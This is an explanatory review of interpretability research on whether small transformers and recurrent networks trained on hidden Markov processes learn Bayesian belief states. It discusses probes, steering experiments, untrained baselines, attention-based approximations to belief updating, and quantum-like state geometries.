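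Simplex (2025), the research organisation that Shai and Paul Riechers founded to continue this work, addressed the missing circuit in a progress report. Bayesian updating processes one token at a time, and each new belief depends on the previous one. An attention layer instead adds up information from all earlier positions at once, and what it takes from each position can depend only on what is stored there. Simplex worked out how an observer under this restriction could best approximate the Bayesian belief.

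In Mess3, evidence about the hidden state weakens over time because the process may have changed state since. With the numbers above, it loses 15% of its strength at each step. An attention head can reproduce this decay by giving each token 0.85 times the weight of the token after it. The resulting sum only approximates the true belief, because an exact update multiplies and rescales, so a token's effect depends on the belief before the update.

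Simplex found the approximate pattern in the activations after the first attention layer, and a close but imperfect match to the true belief geometry after the MLP layer that follows. They displayed the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Unlike a linear probe, this method does not use the correct beliefs, so the match cannot come from fitting the activations to them. The result is the most direct evidence in this line of work for how a network computes its belief states, but it covers only small transformers trained on versions of one process.

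By September 2026, *The shape of beliefs and abstraction in neural networks* (Riechers, 2026) listed as established that "models learn to effectively perform Bayesian updates over the latent states". The word "effectively" is appropriate because most of this evidence compares the results of updating, not the steps that produce them.

### Which process is running?

Real training text comes from many sources, so a reader who starts in the middle of a document must work out what kind of document it is as well as what is happening in it. Such data is called nonergodic because each sequence comes from a single source, so no one sequence shows the statistics of the whole collection.

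In the simplest example, someone draws one coin from a bag of biased coins and flips it for the whole sequence, and the observer must infer which coin it is. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, calculated how an ideal observer's prediction error should change as it sees more flips, then trained transformers and found that the models' errors converged to the predicted curves.

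One of those curves, the one for a fair coin, unexpectedly rises before it falls. Suppose the bag holds 29 coins, whose chances of heads run from 1/30 to 29/30 in equal steps, and the observer draws the fair one. Before any flips, the observer gives even odds, which is correct for a fair coin and gives an expected loss of one bit per flip. After a single head, coins biased towards heads look more likely, so the observer puts the chance of another head at about 0.66. The expected loss rises to about 1.07 bits and returns to one bit only as further flips bring the observer's estimate back to one half. The trained transformers showed the same temporary rise, so how well they predicted a fair coin depended on which other coins had been in the training data.

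This example also shows that a vector can support prediction without directly representing a hidden state. As one reader of the 2024 forum post observed, an observer needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, not their order. The coin has no memory, so nothing in the environment keeps these counts. An observer can use them to calculate a probability for every coin in the bag, which is a belief about something a person would readily recognise. A network could store the counts, the probabilities, or some mixture and predict equally well, so the prediction errors that Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues measured would be the same in each case.

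The other example is closer to ordinary text. In half of the sequences "Mr." is always followed by "Wonka", and in the other half by "Dursley". At the first "Mr.", the trained transformer gave both names substantial probability. Once one name had appeared, it predicted that name with high confidence after each later "Mr.". It acquired this ability fairly suddenly, with a bump in the training curve that researchers associate with induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. A recurrent network, which has no attention heads, went through a similar transition, so induction heads are only one way for a network to identify which kind of sequence it is reading.

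Studying how a network represents such knowledge requires sources with hidden states of their own. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (2026), Ray, Riechers and Shai mixed two versions of Mess3 with different parameters. Both use the same three tokens, so no single token identifies the source, and each sequence stays with one source for all 127 tokens. The combined process is an HMM with six hidden states, three from each source, and no transitions between the two sets.

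An ideal observer's belief now has two levels. Suppose the observer gives the first source a probability of 0.7 and, if that source is running, would assign its three states 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the second source is running, the figures are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The full belief state multiplies each list by the probability of its source:

(0.35, 0.21, 0.14, 0.18, 0.06, 0.06)

As evidence for the first source accumulates, the first three numbers grow and the last three shrink towards zero. Each source's fractal, plotted in three dimensions, expands or contracts with that source's probability and sweeps out a cone.

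Ray and colleagues found both cones with a linear probe. On strings not used to fit the probe, its R² was about 0.985 for the trained network and about 0.45 for an untrained one. A probe can therefore extract a fair amount from a network that has learned nothing, presumably because even random weights pass on some information about recent tokens.

This experiment is also the test the forum commenter proposed. Beliefs over six states vary in five dimensions, while probabilities for three tokens vary in only two. The network therefore kept much information that made no difference to its current prediction. The probe found this information in a single layer, unlike with Random-Random-XOR.

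Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the network could have stored the same information differently, with the probability of each source in one place and an unscaled belief for each source elsewhere, again using five dimensions. In the example, it would hold 0.7, then (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), then (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The high R² is evidence for the scaled version, because a linear probe can add stored values but cannot multiply them, as it would need to do with 0.7 and 0.5. In the scaled version, a linear probe can read how likely the first source is by adding three entries, but finding which state that source is in, if it is running, requires a division. Ray and colleagues also report that the predicted geometry emerges most cleanly when the network's initial weights are small, so the clean result depends partly on how they set up training.

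### Several processes at once

A source can also have several parts that run side by side, such as the weather, a journey and an argument in a story. The number of probabilities needed to cover every combination of their states grows quickly with the number of parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five processes at once, three versions of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk process, and merged their outputs into a single token with 432 possible values. The token's number doesn't show that it has parts. Each process has a three-dimensional state vector, so a joint description of all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate descriptions need two each, or ten in total.

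About eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activations, whereas the joint description would have required 135. Each process had its own two-dimensional subspace, roughly at right angles to the others. A network with a 480-dimensional residual stream gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain this structure. The result is encouraging for interpreting large models because the network separated its data into the same parts the designers had put in, although nothing in its training explicitly identified those parts.

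The transformers still favored separate parts when this made their predictions worse. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. An ideal observer who suspects that a token is random should discount what it indicates about all five processes together, so the five beliefs become correlated and separate descriptions lose information. Early in training, the transformers nevertheless settled on about ten dimensions, which left out these correlations. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later used additional dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

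Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues point out that, for each of the five processes, the state vector corresponds one to one with the probabilities of that process's next output. A network that tracked only those probabilities would therefore have the same information as one that tracked the state vectors. The experiments examine how a network arranges predictive information, and do not repeat the Random-Random-XOR test on a larger scale.

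## Tests of whether a network uses the belief state a probe finds

Anyone who knows the matrices of an HMM can compute its belief state from the tokens alone. The tokens enter the network at the first layer, so the activations carry some information about the belief state whether or not the network learned to use it. Recovering the belief state with a probe therefore doesn't show how much of the probe's success is due to training, or whether the rest of the network depends on the information the probe finds.

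Later layers may ignore the quantity a probe decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, gives two more reasons to distrust an accurate probe. The probe may rely on a feature that is only correlated with its target, as a word's frequency is with its part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

A probe can miss information that a network uses, and it can find information that the network does not use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the positions that show the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those positions, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the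 answer. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a result similar to the final-layer one in a network designed to solve puzzles. Removing the directions that probes used to read a puzzle's constraints did about as much damage as removing random directions.

Some probes find directions that affect the network's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction found by a probe for truth changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing a few randomly chosen features changed it on 0.7%.

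*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each kind of evidence supports. A probe shows that an activation and a quantity vary together. An intervention shows that a particular change to the activation alters the output under the conditions tested, but not that the altered part is the whole mechanism. The Mess3 network suits interventions because researchers can compute the correct output for any belief.

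### Steering the Mess3 network

Emneby and colleagues took the network that Shai and colleagues trained and ran all 9,840 strings of one to eight tokens through it. They recorded the last token's activation after the final normalisation step, just before the unembedding. To steer with a probe, they chose a target belief and made the smallest change to the activation that moved the probe's reading by the required amount. They then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those the target belief implies. They started near each corner of the triangle of beliefs and tried 496 targets spread evenly across it.

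They compared three ways of choosing the directions. Ordinary regression fits the beliefs as closely as possible. Ridge regression also fits the beliefs but adds a regularisation penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to discourage large weights. Distributed alignment search swaps part of the activation between two inputs, without trying to decode beliefs, and adjusts which part it swaps until the output changes as it should.

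| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after intervention | Angle to the plane found by alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.21 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

Both kinds of error are mean squared errors. The ordinary probe's readings were typically within about one percentage point, yet steering with it barely changed the output. The ridge probe's readings were typically off by about six points, but its error after steering was about a hundred times smaller.

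Emneby and colleagues picked the ridge penalty that gave the best steering, so selection accounts for part of this success. But they chose among only about a dozen probes, each fitted to decode beliefs without any information about interventions. One of these probes still came within 29° of the plane that alignment search found. In 64 dimensions, two random planes would be nearly perpendicular.

### Why the best-fitting probe steers so badly

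The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Principal component analysis yields directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, so regression can set the weight on each direction separately. Let *z* be an activation's coordinate along one direction and *f* the belief in one hidden state, both measured from their averages. Ridge regression chooses the weight *w* that minimises the sum of (*wz* − *f*)² over all *n* samples, plus λ*w*². Setting the derivative to zero gives *w* = Σ*zf* / (Σ*z*² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by *n* gives

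*w* = covariance / (variance + λ/*n*)

The covariance measures how the coordinate and the belief vary together, and the variance measures how much the coordinate varies. Ordinary regression sets λ = 0 and divides by the variance alone, so a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight.

Suppose an activation has two directions, and the network's output depends only on the one that varies more. The target has a variance of 1, and the ridge penalty λ satisfies λ/*n* = 0.1.

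| | Direction the output depends on | Direction with no effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.000001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1.9 | 0.0003 |
| Weight, ordinary regression | 0.475 | 300 |
| Weight, ridge regression | 0.463 | 0.003 |
| Change that raises the ordinary probe's reading by 1 | 0.000005 | 0.0033 |
| Change that raises the ridge probe's reading by 1 | 2.16 | 0.014 |

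Ordinary regression decodes the target with an error of 0.0075, against 0.098 for ridge regression, because the second direction contains a little extra information about the target. But the smallest change that raises the ordinary probe's reading is mostly along this second direction, which has a weight of 300. It barely affects the first direction, which the output depends on, so the output stays the same. To raise the ridge probe's reading, the smallest change is along the first direction.

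The Mess3 network shows the same imbalance. One direction with a standard deviation of about a billionth held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Directions that have no effect alone might still have one in combination, so Emneby and colleagues ran alignment search on the seven directions that together held more than 99.9% of the squared weight. The search found no combination that affected the output.

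In a finite sample, chance alone produces small covariances. With 10,000 samples, the second direction in the example would typically have a covariance of about 0.00001 with an unrelated target. Ordinary regression would still give that direction a weight of about 10, about twenty times the weight on the direction that matters. The Mess3 data include every string up to the maximum length, so sampling noise cannot explain the result there. Instead, the low-variance directions carry a little real information about the belief, but the output does not depend on it.

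For the same reason, testing a probe on fresh data may not reveal the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the Mess3 strings, the ordinary probe still decoded them about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, but steering with it still had no effect.

### What this means for the fractal

The two probes give nearly the same weight to any direction whose variance is well above λ/*n*, and these directions account for most of the picture. A probe that always guessed the average belief in Mess3 would have an error of at least 0.13, so an error of 0.004 leaves at most about 3% of the variation unexplained. The ordinary probe leaves less than 0.1%. The broad arrangement of beliefs therefore comes from directions that affect the output. The fine fractal detail depends on low-variance directions, and the ones with nearly all the weight have no effect on the output.

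This is partly because Emneby and colleagues intervened after the final normalisation, where only the unembedding remains. The unembedding turns the activation into three scores, one per token. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the output can depend on just two independent directions out of 64. These differences are logarithms of the odds between tokens, as in the argument by Liu and colleagues described earlier. The fractal is a pattern of probabilities, which a linear map can only approximate from logarithms of odds. The pictures drawn from the ridge probe and alignment search are both visibly distorted.

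The successful steering shows that the network's output depends on a belief-like plane. But in Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so any plane that controls the network's next-token probabilities will resemble a belief state. The experiment also did not test whether the network uses that plane to update its beliefs when the next token arrives. Attention layers read only what earlier layers have produced, so a change made after the last layer cannot reach later positions.

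In their other experiment, Emneby and colleagues intervened much earlier in a network, at layer 8 of the language model Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted probes for the person's birth year. They then copied the activation's component along the probe's direction from one person's prompt into another's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the first person's. With the ordinary probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe reduced it to 7.1 and alignment search to 6.4, so even the best directions gave only partial control.

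In this case, fresh data did reveal the ordinary probe's poor generalisation, as its decoding error rose from 0.05 on the prompts used to fit it to 0.38 on new ones. Ridge regression did not simply favour whatever varied most in this experiment. The successful ridge direction largely excluded the most variable direction, which had about 6,700 times its variance.

### Belief states in untrained networks

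Even a regularised probe might succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* with 15 small transformers, five in each of three settings, trained on HMMs with four hidden states and six tokens. The transition probabilities were the same in every setting, but the tokens revealed the hidden state to different degrees. In the easy setting, three of the four states each emitted one token with a probability above 0.7. In the hard setting, no state emitted any token with a probability above 0.25.

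A ridge probe recovered the correct beliefs from the trained networks with an R² of 0.93 in the easy setting, 0.85 in the medium and 0.78 in the hard. These figures are not good evidence of learned belief states without a comparison, so Abdullah X fitted the same kind of probe to untrained networks with random weights, and to a plain record of the last four tokens. The errors below are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another.

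| Setting | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The trained networks did not reliably outperform the untrained ones, and the record of four tokens did at least as well in every setting. As in Ray and colleagues' experiment, random weights evidently pass on information about recent tokens, here enough to match a trained network.

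How much this counts against learned belief states depends on how much the trained networks had learned. Training stopped once a network's loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This threshold was too loose in the hard setting. The emission and transition matrices imply that a predictor that ignored the context and always assigned each token a probability equal to its overall frequency would be within about 0.006 nats of optimal, so it would meet the threshold without any belief state. The trained networks ended up 0.019 nats from optimal, about three times as far. The hard setting therefore provides almost no evidence about what a well-trained network would represent.

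The other settings are more informative. In the medium setting, the constant guess is about 0.04 to 0.11 nats worse than optimal, so a network had to use the context to meet the target, but it could still have left between a fifth and a half of the available improvement unlearned. In the easy setting, the constant guess is at most about 0.18 nats worse than optimal, so the networks left at least a tenth of the improvement unlearned. The finding of no advantage therefore applies to networks that had learned part of their task.

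### Why random networks failed in other studies

Several earlier experiments, including Ray and colleagues' on a mixture of two Mess3 processes, found a large gap between trained and untrained networks. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on Mess3 and on processes with no finite HMM. In each case, random networks fitted the predicted geometry poorly. For one of these processes, training reduced the error by more than 80%.

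The processes differ in how long old evidence stays useful. In Mess3, evidence keeps about half of its strength after four steps. In Abdullah X's process, it keeps only about 65% at each step, so less than a fifth remains after four, and the last four tokens contain most of what an observer needs. Ray and colleagues' mixture requires a longer memory than either, because weak evidence about which source is running accumulates over the whole sequence.

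Studies also use different measures, which can make compatible results seem to conflict. Suppose a probe of an untrained network has an R² of 0.9, which leaves 10% of the variation unexplained. If training the network then cuts the probe's root-mean-square error by 80%, the squared error falls to a twenty-fifth of its original value and R² rises to 0.996. One researcher could correctly report that beliefs are highly decodable from the untrained network, and another that training removes most of the error.

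This doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, since Abdullah X's trained and untrained networks had similar errors on the same measure. The amount of training probably explains some of the rest. Abdullah X's networks trained on at most 36,000 sequences of 40 tokens, counting up to 30 passes through the same 1,200 sequences. Most of Riechers and colleagues' networks trained on about 500 million sequences of eight tokens. The results are compatible if belief states that go beyond recent tokens emerge only with enough training, on a process where a long memory improves prediction. But neither Shai and colleagues nor Riechers and colleagues fitted a probe to the recent tokens, so we don't know how much of their Mess3 result a short history could reproduce.

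An untrained network is also a fairly weak baseline. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used a stronger one. A language model wrote ordinary text while an artificial hidden variable influenced its word choices. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring and could move only between neighbours. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the correct beliefs about the variable with an R² of 0.49. The baseline was a second transformer, trained on text with the same eight influences on word choice but with a variable that could jump from any state to any other. It reached 0.41 when tested on the first kind of text.

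Most of the first transformer's score therefore comes from recognising the eight influences, which does not require knowing how the variable moves. Only the remaining 0.08 can be credited to knowledge of the ring. As a check, Jerpelea compared the two transformers on only the part of each document before the variable first changed state, where knowing the ring cannot help, and they did equally well.

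### Swapping and forcing states

Abdullah X also intervened on the trained networks by replacing one input's activation with another's. An automatic method sorted the activations into four groups, which were then matched to the four hidden states. If the groups mark differences that the network uses, a replacement from the same group should change the output less than one from a different group.

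The difference between the two kinds of swap was largest in the easy setting, where a swap within a group changed the output by 0.009 nats on average and a swap between groups changed it by 0.236. The average changes were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium setting, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard setting.

The forcing test replaced the network's activation at one position with the average activation of a group. The output should then match the token probabilities of the corresponding hidden state, which are known exactly.

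| Setting | Distance from the correct output: no change | After forcing the correct group | After forcing a wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium settings, forcing the activation to the correct group's average helped, but forcing it to a wrong group's average did not. In the hard setting, the choice of group made almost no difference. Even in the easy setting, the output remained well short of the target. One reason is that the target is calculated as if the hidden state were known, while each group's average comes from inputs that usually leave the state uncertain. In the easy setting, an ideal observer identifies the hidden state correctly only 56% of the time.

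These interventions replaced the whole activation vector after the second and final layer. The network computes its prediction at that position from this vector alone, so a swap substitutes one input's prediction for another's. The results show that the groups sort inputs by what the network predicts next. Neither these results nor steering the Mess3 network shows whether the vector represents a belief about hidden states or only a set of next-token odds.

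The groups also provide the clearest sign that training had an effect. Abdullah X counted how often activations moved from one group to another as new tokens arrived, and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. In the medium setting, the trained networks came closer than the untrained ones for all five pairs, with an average error of 0.221 compared with 0.271 for the untrained networks. In the easy setting, the errors were almost the same, at 0.114 for the trained networks and 0.120 for the untrained ones.

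### What a sound test includes

A sound test needs two baselines. A probe on an untrained network shows how much of the belief state can be recovered from the architecture and the input alone, and a probe fitted directly to the most recent tokens shows how much can be recovered from a short memory. The comparison is informative only if the trained network predicts much better than a constant guess and if remembering more tokens than the second baseline uses improves prediction.

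The test then needs an intervention whose correct outcome is known in advance, and a baseline to compare it with. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they used such maps to intervene on language models with random weights, in a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The models could not do the task, but the interventions changed their output as the proposed algorithm predicted in 100% of cases. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence when the map behind it is complicated. The result does not apply to methods restricted to linear maps, such as the alignment search on Mess3.

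To test whether a network uses more of the belief state than the next-token odds, researchers would have to intervene where two beliefs give the same next-token prediction but lead to different later ones. In the Zero-One-Random process, the strings "10" and "01" produce two such beliefs. A researcher could give the network "10", shift its activation at an early layer towards the belief that belongs to "01", and then supply a 0. If the network uses the belief state, its prediction just after the shift should stay at even odds, and after the 0 it should predict 0 instead of the 1 it would have predicted without the shift.

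If the later prediction changed in this way, it would be strong evidence that the network carries the belief forward and updates it. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret in a transformer than in a recurrent network, because only in the transformer can later positions attend to the original tokens and bypass the altered activation. The same problem arises in pretrained language models.

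## Experiments in which learned states differ from beliefs about hidden states

A network can predict a hidden process almost as well as an ideal observer while some of its internal states differ from that observer's beliefs. Researchers have found several reasons for this. Attention layers cannot apply Bayes' rule one token at a time, so states in the middle of a transformer follow a different formula. Some processes have no finite set of hidden states for an observer to hold beliefs about. When a source has several hidden parts, networks tend to track each part separately, even if this loses correlations between them.

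### Attention adds up evidence

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out in detail the approximation to Bayes' rule that Simplex's progress report describes. They trained single-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and compared a formula with the activations after the attention step and after the MLP step.

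The formula follows from what attention can do. The first attention layer has only the separate tokens to work with, so it can at most start from the belief an observer holds before seeing anything and add one correction per token:

state after *d* tokens = π + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d

Here π is the starting belief, which is one third for each state in Mess3. The correction for a token is the belief an observer would form about the current state from that token alone, minus π. Piotrowski and colleagues call this constrained belief updating.

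Versions of Mess3 differ in *x*, the probability of moving to each of the other two states, and α, the probability of emitting the new state's most likely token. The original experiment used *x* = 0.05 and α = 0.85. An observer who has seen only a single A, just now, gives the A-state a probability of 0.85, so the correction is 0.85 − ⅓, or about 0.517. If the A arrived one token earlier, the correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3*x*, which is also 0.85 in this version, to about 0.439. After two As, the additive formula therefore gives the A-state

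0.333 + 0.517 + 0.439 ≈ 1.289

and gives the other two states about −0.145 each. The three numbers still add up to one, because the entries of each correction add up to zero, but they cannot be probabilities. Exact Bayesian updating gives 0.975 for the A-state and 0.013 for each of the others.

The formula overshoots because it sums a separate correction for each token, so it counts every token in full. After one A, an observer already expects another, so the second A is weak evidence, and an exact update gives it less weight.

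The size of the discrepancy depends on the version of Mess3. The table compares the original with one that Piotrowski and colleagues studied closely, in which the hidden state changes more often and the tokens reveal less about it.

| Tokens seen | Exact belief in the A-state (*x* = 0.05, α = 0.85) | Additive formula | Exact belief in the A-state (*x* = 0.15, α = 0.6) | Additive formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
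| A | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.975 | 1.289 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| AAA | 0.988 | 1.662 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| ten As | 0.989 | 3.100 | 0.818 | 0.924 |

In the second version, the additive state could pass for a slightly overconfident belief. In the first, it soon leaves the simplex altogether. But the figures for the first version are calculations and not measurements. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the activations after attention when α was between 0.2 and 0.6, and that the match gradually worsened outside that range. (They also print a shorthand version of the formula that normalises each row of a token's matrix separately. It is not equivalent for Mess3, and would give 0.79 after two As instead of 1.289.)

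The additive states also form a fractal. Each new token shrinks the whole pattern towards the centre by the same factor and then shifts it by a fixed amount, so the smaller copies are undistorted, whereas Bayes' rule distorts every copy in the true belief geometry. The MLP step stretches some regions of the additive pattern and compresses others, and the result closely resembles the true geometry. A researcher who looked only at the end of the network would find something like Bayesian beliefs and miss the different pattern halfway through, which contains much of the same information.

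Even the final states are not purely beliefs. Beliefs about three states vary in two dimensions, but in the version with *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the two largest principal components explained only 77% of the variation in the final activations. Adding the third raised this to 98%.

### How attention weights fit the formula

The additive formula seems to conflict with how attention works. An attention head gives each position a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to one. But in the original version of Mess3, the formula gives the newest token's correction a weight of 1, the previous token's 0.85, the one before that 0.72, and so on, so the sum of the weights grows with every token.

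Piotrowski and colleagues showed how a network can reconcile the two. Attention multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the token at that position, and this vector can be any length needed. If a position gives the previous token a weight of 0.1, that token's vector must be 8.5 times as long as the correction to contribute 0.85 times the correction. The next position gives the same token a weight of 0.085, so the token contributes 0.085 × 8.5 = 0.72 times the correction, as the formula requires. The correction for the newest token comes partly from its own embedding, which is already in the residual stream.

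The trained networks largely followed this scheme. Attention weights fell off with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors pointed to the three corners of a triangle, one for each token. The second position gave the first an unusually large weight, and the vector at the first position was correspondingly short. One prediction failed. The embeddings at the first two positions pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain why. For interpreting networks, the scheme implies that an attention weight alone does not show how much a token contributes, because the length of the vector matters just as much.

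A different limit appears when *x* is greater than one third. At *x* = 0.5, the hidden state changes at every step, so an A one token ago is evidence against the A-state now, while an A two tokens ago is evidence for it. The factor 1 − 3*x* is −0.5, so each correction changes sign with every further step. A single attention head cannot reproduce this, because its attention weights cannot be negative. Transformers with one head predicted worse and showed a distorted belief geometry. In transformers with two heads, one head handled tokens at even distances and the other handled tokens at odd distances, using vectors that pointed the opposite way, and the final states showed the true geometry again. Whether a network learns recognisable belief states can therefore depend on how many attention heads it has.

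### Longer training does not always bring states closer to beliefs

If the remaining errors came only from too little training, a probe's error should keep falling as training continues. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, tested this by training sixteen four-layer transformers on the original version of Mess3 for ten million steps, ten times as long as in the original experiment. The transformers' prediction error and the error of a linear probe for the exact beliefs both fell steadily throughout.

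Farrugia-Roberts then trained one network for 100 million steps. The probe's error fell for about the first 30 million steps, but later rose and seemed to level off. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact beliefs, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests the network's states approach a nearby pattern it can compute.

A simple model explains how this could make the error fall and then rise. Suppose the activations move towards a limit that lies a small distance from the exact beliefs. Early in training, the activations are far from both, so moving towards the limit also brings them closer to the exact beliefs. Later, they may pass close to the exact beliefs on the way to the limit. The error is smallest at that point, and then rises until it equals the squared distance between the limit and the exact beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts devised this model after seeing the error rise, and it correctly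 predicted that the error would later level off. The simplest version of the model did not fit the exact shape of the curve, and a single long run cannot establish that other networks behave the same way. Still, this run is a reason not to assume that a network's states would become exact beliefs with enough training.

### States without a list of hypotheses

In Mess3, the belief states exist and the network approximates them. The Bloch Walk process, by contrast, has no finite HMM, so there is no finite set of hidden states over which the network could represent a probability distribution.

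The process is nevertheless simple to predict. It emits the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an ideal observer needs to keep only two numbers, *u* and *v*. With the parameters that Riechers and colleagues used, the next token is 0 with probability ¼ + 0.0687*v* and 1 with probability ¼ − 0.0687*v*. In the same way, it is 2 with probability ¼ + 0.0687*u* and 3 with probability ¼ − 0.0687*u*. Both numbers start at zero, and a fixed rule updates them after each token. When a 0 arrives, for example, the new values are

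*v*′ = (0.0687 + 0.25*v*) / (0.25 + 0.0687*v*) and *u*′ = −0.2404*u* / (0.25 + 0.0687*v*)

The denominator is the probability of the token that arrived, as in the belief update for an HMM.

| Tokens seen | *v* | *u* | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
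| 00 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 02 | −0.264 | 0.275 | 0.232 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.231 |

The last row shows that a 0 makes another 0 more likely, but if a 2 follows that 0, a 1 becomes more likely than a 0.

The point (*u*, *v*) always stays inside a circle of radius one. Drawing a polygon around the circle and treating its corners as hidden states doesn't recover ordinary beliefs, because the process has no finite HMM. With a square, for example, every point in the circle can be described as a mixture of the four corners, but the description fails at the next update. If the process were at the corner where *u* and *v* are both 1, a token 1 would move it to *u* = −1.33 and *v* = 1, which is outside the square and would need a negative probability for at least one corner.

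Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on this process, on the Moon process and on Mess3. Each network had four layers of 64 dimensions and read sequences of eight tokens. They then used a linear probe to try to recover two kinds of state from the activations of all layers together. One was the state in the smallest exact description of the process, such as *u* and *v* for the Bloch Walk. The other was the state in a classical approximation that predicts from only the last three tokens. For the Bloch Walk, this approximation has 64 states, one for each possible sequence of three tokens, so it would just fit into the 64 dimensions of one layer.

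To check the result, they measured the angle between the two correct state vectors for each pair of input strings and compared it with the angle between the two vectors that the probe read from the network.

| Process | Agreement (R²) with the smallest exact description | Agreement (R²) with the three-token approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
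| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

The ranges cover a transformer and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. During training, the fit to the exact description of the Bloch Walk improved greatly, while the fit to the approximation stayed poor.

The three-token approximation is a weak alternative, which makes the comparison less decisive. It also fits badly for Mess3, which has an ordinary three-state HMM, so a bad fit does not show that a process lacks a finite HMM. After three tokens, the approximation always assigns probability 1 to one of its states, whereas the activations vary smoothly. A better alternative would be an HMM with a few well-chosen states that predicts the Bloch Walk almost perfectly. The experiments do show that the networks' states do more than record recent tokens, and that they follow a compact description that is not a set of probabilities.

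The Bloch Walk result also has a simpler explanation. Because *u* and *v* are rescaled differences between next-token probabilities, a network that linearly represented only its current prediction would pass the test. Riechers and colleagues also studied a process called FRDN, which avoids this problem because it emits only two tokens, so its next-token probabilities vary in one dimension while its state varies in three. For suitable parameters, it also has no finite HMM. All four kinds of network represented this state much better than untrained networks did. That comparison matters because the process has at most 510 strings of up to eight tokens, and a probe with 256 inputs has considerable freedom to fit so few.

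These states are not beliefs about hidden states, but people can still understand some of them. For example, a positive *v* makes 0 more likely than 1. In this case, a person could read beliefs about upcoming tokens from the network, but it would be a mistake to interpret them as uncertainty over a finite set of hidden situations.

### Quantum mathematics on ordinary computers

Riechers and colleagues call the states of the Bloch Walk "quantum" and those of the Moon process "post-quantum". The mathematics comes from physics, but the networks ran on ordinary graphics processors and were trained on ordinary sequences of tokens.

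A classical bit has two states of certainty, 0 and 1, and every uncertain state is a mixture of the two. A quantum bit, or qubit, has a continuous range of states of certainty, which physicists picture as the surface of a ball, with the mixtures inside. The circle that contains *u* and *v* is a slice through this ball, and the update rule is the one physicists use for a qubit after a measurement. "Post-quantum" refers to hypothetical theories that allow other shapes, and is unrelated to post-quantum encryption.

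A network can use these shapes because its activations are lists of nearly continuous numbers, and nothing requires a point in its residual stream to be a mixture of a few corners. The claim that no finite classical system can generate the Bloch Walk applies to exact probabilities and to machines with a finite number of memory states. A computer that stores *u* and *v* to many decimal places also has finitely many states, but it has enough to approximate the probabilities so closely that the error hardly matters in practice.

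This does not give neural networks the power of quantum computers, because each additional qubit can quadruple the number of dimensions a network needs to track the system. Riechers and colleagues estimate that imitating the roughly 4,000 qubits needed to break a common form of encryption would take more neurons than there are atoms in the observable universe.

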